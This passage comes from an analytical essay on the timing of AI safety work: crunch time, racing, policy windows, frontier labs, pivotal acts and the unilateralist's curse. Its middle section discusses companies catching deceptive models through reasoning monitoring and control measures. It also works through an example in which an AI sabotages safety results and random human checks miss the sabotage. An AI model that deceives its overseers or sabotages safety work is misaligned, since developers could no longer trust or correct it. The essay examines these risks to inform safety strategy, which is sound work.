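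The same example shows why hurrying at this point is dangerous. The company would make two and a half years of progress in three months, and people would have only those three months to check it. If the risk of losing control grows with that speed, r rises along with the prize. Anyone defending speed has to show that the American risk would still be well below the Chinese one after American companies had cut precautions to stay ahead.

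The defence also works only when the rival is close. If a company is nine months ahead and can see what its rival is doing, launching today instead of in three months adds unnecessary risk without reducing the chance of a Chinese victory. Someone who says both that the United States has a large lead and that it can't spare a few months for safety has to explain why the lead doesn't allow for that delay.

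## The argument from crunch time in AI safety

Many people who work on AI safety reject the case for racing China, but some of them also base their arguments on a closing window, which they call crunch time. The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*, a podcast episode with the researcher Ajeya Cotra, describes it as the period in which AI could rapidly speed up its own development. People who believe this period is near may bet on untested research, support hurried laws, or build the technology they fear.

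### When an hour of work counts most

In 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that the best time to work on reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or permanent ruin) depends on the kind of work. A researcher who starts decades ahead may study the wrong danger, because distant dangers are hard to see clearly, or may struggle with a problem that later tools would make easy. Ord thought specific research done that early could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

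Training, recruiting and changing a movement's direction are worth more when done early, because their benefits accumulate. An early hour of recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later. Experts surveyed at the time gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040. Ord therefore advised people to spend the next decade mostly building up skills, money and supporters, and to leave most research on specific risks until later.

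That advice assumes there will be a later. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, pointed out that if AI arrives early, few people will have worked on its dangers by then, so each extra hour will have counted for more. The paper assumes that every doubling of the total work adds the same amount to the chance of success. One more unit of work on a scenario is then worth an amount proportional to

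p × n / r

where p is the probability of the scenario, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is the total work that people will have done by the time they need the answer.

Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to compare AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving 20 to 70 years away. Their median guesses were that the early arrival was 0.22 times as likely, that today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that ten times as much work would go into the problem if AI came late. Multiplying these makes work aimed at an early arrival about 3.3 times as valuable as work aimed at a late one. In a second model, which counted only how today's work attracts more work, work aimed at a late arrival was about 1.5 times as valuable. In the first model, the lowest answers to each question would make work aimed at an early arrival about an eighth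 as valuable as work aimed at a late one, and the highest would make it 150 times as valuable.

A foundation could use the first model to divide a budget of $20 million. It thinks there is a 20% chance that AI arrives early, in which case other funders will have spent $10 million on the problem, and an 80% chance that it arrives late, in which case they will have spent $100 million. If today's work is equally relevant to both, the foundation should choose the early share, x, so that the last dollar does as much good in either case:

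0.2 / (10 + x) = 0.8 / (100 + 20 − x)

This gives an x of $16 million, so four-fifths of the money should go to the scenario with a one-in-five chance. The result depends heavily on what others are doing.

| Others' spending if AI arrives early | Foundation's spending on an early arrival | Foundation's spending on a late arrival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10 million | $16 million | $4 million |
| $20 million | $8 million | $12 million |
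| $30 million | Nothing | $20 million |

The example assumes that work for one scenario is useless in the other, which is rarely quite true. It also shows that following this theory requires accepting little risk. If AI arrives late, the foundation has wasted $16 million, but it hasn't made AI more dangerous.

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* applied similar reasoning to when funders should spend, and concluded in its title that "we should probably be spending more now".

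### Is this the decisive time?

MacAskill once doubted that people alive today have unusual influence. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) measures a time's influence by how much good people can expect to do by spending a given amount of money or labour directly. If a later time will be more influential, people who care about the distant future should save resources for that time. At a 5% real return, money invested for 200 years grows about 17,000-fold.

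MacAskill argues mainly from base rates. If a hundred trillion people are still to live, the starting chance that someone alive today is among the million most influential is one in a hundred million. To raise that to one in ten, a person would need evidence about ten million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. For a clinical trial result that just reaches the usual standard of significance, that ratio is about three. So people who conclude that they live at the decisive moment should suspect their own reasoning, as they would suspect the shuffling if someone dealt them a pack of cards in perfect order.

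People have believed before that a window of opportunity was closing. MacAskill quotes Li Si, an adviser to the Chinese state of Qin, who urged its ruler to conquer his rivals without delay because "This is the one moment in ten thousand ages". Qin unified China in 221 BC, and its dynasty collapsed about 15 years later.

MacAskill also argued from the growth of knowledge. A well-educated European in 1600, who believed that witches could summon storms, would have done more good by passing money on to the present than by trying to improve the distant future directly. People today may be in the same position relative to later generations.

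Mogensen criticised both arguments in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* (2023) and found ambiguities in MacAskill's definition of influence. An obvious weakness of the base-rate argument is that we know more about our position than a random draw would tell us. We live on one planet, early in what might be a long history, during exceptionally fast technological growth. MacAskill had anticipated this objection and replied that the same facts would make any time in the next few centuries about as influential as today.

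By 2025 MacAskill had largely changed his mind. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that people who reasoned from the details of a technology had predicted the pandemic, solar power and AI better than those who assumed broad trends would continue. He also gave a reason to think the next five to ten years were special. Investment in AI was growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, a shift that can happen only once.

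Ord remained less sure of the date. *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) gave a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. Ord thought governments and universities should prepare more for an early arrival, but that AI safety researchers might already be betting on one instead of merely insuring against it. A book, for example, takes about five years to have much effect. Ord saw a one-in-five chance that transformative AI would come first, so a book kept 80% of its expected value. If the acceleration of 2026 has raised that chance to a half, the book still keeps 50%, which may be enough if it was several times better than the alternatives.

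The best use of time and money also depends on who is spending them. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) estimated that preventing an AI takeover would be worth 30–50% more if AI research became fully automated around 2035 than if it did so by 2027, because society would have had more time to prepare for other problems. If both dates were equally likely, a researcher should therefore concentrate on 2027 only if their work would reduce the risk by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 times as many percentage points in that scenario as in the later one. Forethought judged that experienced researchers could plausibly achieve this, but that funders would usually do better to focus on the later date, because new projects need time to absorb money.

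If this is the most influential decade in history, good work is more valuable and mistakes are worse by the same factor. A project with a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of doing equal harm is worth attempting in any decade, but not if those odds are reversed, however influential the decade is. Greater influence can justify larger sacrifices by the people doing the work, because the work becomes more valuable while their sleep and savings don't. It gives them no new reason to run a project that would probably do harm.

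Even personal sacrifice can go too far. A researcher who works 80 hours a week might burn out after two years, while a colleague who works 50 could continue for ten. The first will have done 60% more work than the second if AI arrives in two years, but less than a third as much if it arrives in ten. If every hour counts equally, working 80 hours is better only when the chance of AI arriving early is above 85%. If an hour counts ten times as much when AI comes early, the ratio Cotton-Barratt's colleagues guessed for the volume of other work, that threshold falls to 36%.

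### Research that has to be ready in time

In January 2025 Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, asked what an AI company should do if it expected to build AI by 2027 that could replace its best researchers, and was willing to delay by at most three months. He assumed that safety researchers would make no major breakthroughs and have to rely on improved versions of existing tools.

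The plan's minimum goals were to keep thieves from stealing the model and to make sure that the first AI that could greatly speed up safety research was not secretly working against the company. If the company achieved both, it could use that AI to do a century's worth of human safety research in less than a year.

Hobbhahn wanted companies to catch deceptive models by keeping models writing out their reasoning in language people can follow, and by monitoring both the reasoning and the actions. If the written reasoning became unreliable, companies would rely on "control", meaning restrictions designed to prevent harm even if the model is trying to cause it. Hobbhahn described the plan as trying everything available with almost no theory behind it, and compared it to fitting a car with brakes before anyone had considered seatbelts or airbags.

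The risk here is reliance on unproven methods. Written reasoning may already be less dependable, judging by what employees told Mills about unreleased models.

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to rely more on AI for safety research as their models improve. This creates a further problem, because having people check everything the AI produces slows the work down, but leaving some of it unchecked may give the AI enough power to take over.

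A safety project might take people ten months. An AI could do the work in one month, but people would need another four to check all the results, for a total of five. If they checked only a random quarter of the results, the project would take two months. But if the AI had sabotaged four results, there would be about a 32% chance that the checkers looked at none of them, and the chance of missing all the sabotage would be higher if they couldn't always recognise it.

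An unproven safety method is better than nothing if the company will build the system anyway, but it can do harm when managers treat it as a reason to go ahead. For example, a company that faces a 20% risk of catastrophe and has a break-even risk of 17% should wait. Its researchers then devise a monitoring system that they think lowers the risk to 10%, and the managers launch. If the monitoring really lowers the risk only to 18%, the company has launched above its break-even risk, which it would not have done without the new method.

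AI might also solve the technical problems but not others. In *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that people cannot always leave challenges such as AI-enabled autocracy to future AI systems. A coup before trustworthy AI arrives would determine who gets to instruct that AI.

### Laws that can pass only now

The political scientist John Kingdon used the term "policy window" in 1984 for the short periods when a major law becomes possible. A window opens only when public attention, a workable proposal and political support coincide.

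Advocates who already have a proposal can make good use of a crisis. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the American drug industry since 1959, and by mid-1962 opponents had badly weakened his bill. Then the public learned that thalidomide, a sedative never approved for general sale in the United States, had caused severe birth defects abroad. Within months Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to prove that new drugs worked. Some AI safety campaigners expect an AI disaster to create a similar opening, and want to have laws drafted beforehand.

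Calls for a pause often include a deadline too. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked companies for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. In 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the field of AI safety, and Nate Soares argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that only an international ban on developing superintelligence would be enough.

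The window for such a ban is probably closing, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computing power. Inspectors can find a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips. But if the number of chips needed fell threefold each year, about 400 would be enough after five years, and inspectors could easily miss them. Governments could control smaller numbers of chips, but they would then have to monitor many more people.

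Campaigners who hurry to use a policy window risk getting badly designed rules. A law that applied only to data centres with 100,000 chips would soon miss most dangerous projects, and politicians might think they had already dealt with the problem. A pause that comes too early also has drawbacks, such as using up the public's patience. Haste can also produce powers that outlast the emergency. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded government surveillance, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and many members had not had time to read it.

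Legislators can reduce this risk by making hurried laws expire. Consider a law that would last ten years and is equally likely to do one unit of good or one unit of harm each year. Its average value is zero. If legislators review it after two years and repeal it if it is harmful, its average value rises to 4 units. If they fail to repeal half of the harmful laws, the average is still 2 units. The Patriot Act shows that such failures are common enough to take seriously. Sixteen of its surveillance powers had expiry dates, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent.

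A treaty is harder to revise than a national law because every party has to agree to changes. That is a reason to start the treaty with measures that will be useful under almost any policy, such as counting chips and reporting accidents, and to leave the exact limits to a body that can update them.

### A place at the frontier

Some people who fear AI have concluded that they must build it. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, published the best-known case for this view. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) argues that researchers can study some dangers only in the most capable models, and that a company at the frontier can influence laws and the rest of the industry. The argument has a deadline because training costs keep rising and a careful group that waits may never be able to catch up.

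People who accept this argument also accept the risk of speeding up AI. A new competitor attracts money and talent, and its rivals may hurry in response. The researcher Stephen Casper says the benefit of the safety community's investments in such companies is doubtful at best. Casper also says that presenting the danger mainly as a technical problem is convenient for the companies, because they could earn trillions of dollars by solving it.

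A simple hypothetical calculation can show what each side needs to believe. If the careful company stays out, its rivals will build a dangerous system in five years, with a 30% risk of catastrophe. If it joins, that date comes a year sooner. Safety work reduces the risk by a tenth each year, so losing a year raises the rivals' risk to about 33%. The careful company's own system would carry a 15% risk.

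The careful company then needs at least an 18% chance of finishing first to make the world safer by joining. If competition made it less careful and raised its own risk to 25%, it would need a 40% chance. Even if it didn't finish first, cutting its rivals' risk by a tenth through its example and research would alone make up for the lost year.

So the case depends mainly on how much such a company changes what others do, and the record is mixed. Anthropic had a working version of its Claude model in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and the race began anyway, which supports the claim that abstaining achieves little. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that called for stronger safeguards as models gained more dangerous abilities, and within eight months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar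 frameworks. OpenAI later allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival did.

The best evidence for the value of being at the frontier is that rival companies supported Amodei's call for a slowdown. An outsider could hardly have won that support. But Anthropic had helped cause the acceleration that prompted the call.

Influence also has to be used at some point. A company can always argue that it should avoid taking a stand that would set it back this year, because it will have more influence next year if it stays competitive. If it reasons this way every year, it speeds up AI development without ever using the influence that was supposed to justify doing so.

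### Desperate plans and acting alone

A careful company that built the first very powerful AI might be tempted to use it to stop everyone else. Yudkowsky and others call this a "pivotal act", meaning an action that decisively removes the danger. Yudkowsky's usual example is an AI that destroys all the world's advanced chips, though he doesn't present it as a plan.

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that companies should not even intend to carry out a "pivotal act", in which one company shuts down dangerous AI projects everywhere by force. If rivals and governments learned of such a plan, they would have good reason to hurry, or to attack the company first. Employees who objected would leave or fight their colleagues, so the company would become less trustworthy as the time to act approached. Critch also argued that even if someone has to stop dangerous AI projects everywhere,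 it does not follow that one company must do it alone. The company could demonstrate the danger and help governments to act.

Defenders of pivotal acts answer that governments will be too slow if the next developer is only months behind. This worry is serious, and both governments' cool response to the pacing proposals in September 2026 gives it some support. But it doesn't show that a company could carry out a pivotal act without causing the war or loss of control it wanted to prevent.

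Acting alone has another drawback, which Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the "unilateralist's curse" in a 2016 paper. When several groups can each take an action that affects everyone, the group that judges it most favourably decides for all of them. The more groups there are, the more likely one of them is to make a mistake.

Take a drastic plan that would do harm, and groups that each have a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it would help.

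| Number of groups able to act | Chance that at least one goes ahead |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

If five groups agreed to act only when at least three of them were in favour, the chance of going ahead with the harmful plan would fall from 41% to about 1%. If each group had a 90% chance of recognising a good plan, the majority would still approve it 99% of the time. These figures assume that the groups make mistakes independently. AI safety researchers read the same essays and talk to one another, so a vote would protect them less than these figures suggest.

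Deadlines make the unilateralist's curse worse, because groups have less time to consult one another and more reason to think that nobody else will act. If haste doubled each group's chance of error from 10% to 20%, the chance that at least one of ten independent groups mistakenly went ahead would rise from 65% to 89%.

Yudkowsky is among the most pessimistic people in the field, but he has warned against desperate schemes. In an April 2022 post usually known as "Death with Dignity", he wrote that humanity would almost certainly not survive AI, and that people should work to improve its chances anyway. He rejected the idea that someone with a clever plan should act as if it will work, since everyone will die if it doesn't. In his view, people who reason like this are no longer thinking about the real world, but about an imaginary one that is easier to save.

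The desperate reasoner relies on the logic of need thresholds, which fails here if the safe course has even a small chance of success. Suppose humanity has a 5% chance of survival through ordinary efforts, and a reckless scheme would succeed 3% of the time but ruin those efforts. Someone who rounds 5% down to zero will choose the scheme and cut the chance of survival from 5% to 3%.

Yudkowsky proposed that people judge their work by how much it improves the odds of survival, on a logarithmic scale. Raising the chance from 1% to 2% then counts for as much as raising it from 33% to 50%, since both double the odds. People who judge their work this way can value modest progress in a nearly hopeless situation, so they have less reason to feel that only a miracle is worth attempting.

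In *Call to vigilance*, Holden Karnofsky (2021) gave similar advice for a different reason. He was concluding a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history, but he didn't end with the usual call to action because he thought it was too unclear which actions would help and which would do harm. He advised readers to take robustly good steps, and otherwise to put themselves in a better position to act when the time came.

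Vigilance is good advice for people who don't yet know what to do, but they also need to decide what would make them act. A person can spend years getting into a position to act, and the best position may be a job at a company that is speeding up AI. Before taking such a job, they could write down what evidence would make them speak out or resign, and show the list to someone outside the company.

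### A lasting task

Casper objects to the idea of a decisive moment. People in AI safety constantly ask about each other's "timelines", which suggests that humanity will succeed or fail at some particular time. Casper thinks history gives little support for this. Transformative technologies have usually spread and caused one problem after another. Nuclear weapons might have allowed one country to control the world in the 1940s, but no country did so.

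Nuclear weapons also show that technical success is not enough. Engineers have made them extremely reliable, but the weapons remain dangerous because of the people and institutions that control them. Casper therefore wants the AI safety community to prioritize transparency, preparation for disasters and governments' ability to regulate. This work never ends, so no one could use a final moment to justify an extreme risk.

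One commenter on Casper's essay argued that AI will probably bring about "a crunch time of a few decades" at most, after which people alive now will have little influence. The commenter reasoned that if people build systems much smarter than themselves, those systems will either solve today's institutional problems or take control away from humans. Casper answered that such views make it easy to justify harmful actions. That is a good reason to be cautious about acting on the belief, but it doesn't make the belief false.

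Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, objected that Casper treated technical and institutional work as rivals. He argued that inventing high-security laboratories wasn't a waste of time, even though some laboratories still study dangerous viruses without adequate precautions. Some people have to develop good precautions while others work on getting them used.

The acceleration of 2026 makes a short decisive period more likely than it seemed when Casper was writing. The nuclear comparison is weaker for AI that speeds up AI research, because nuclear weapons can't be used to design better ones. Still, fast progress doesn't prove that one moment will settle everything. Companies could reach superintelligence within a few years, and disputes over who controls it could still last for decades.

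If the decisive period is close, the institutions Casper wants become more urgent. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that if the past century's technology had arrived in a decade, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted little more than a day. After the first day of the real crisis, most of President Kennedy's advisers still favoured bombing. Regulators who have to respond to an AI emergency in a day will need their staff, legal powers and access to the companies before it begins, and those take years to set up.
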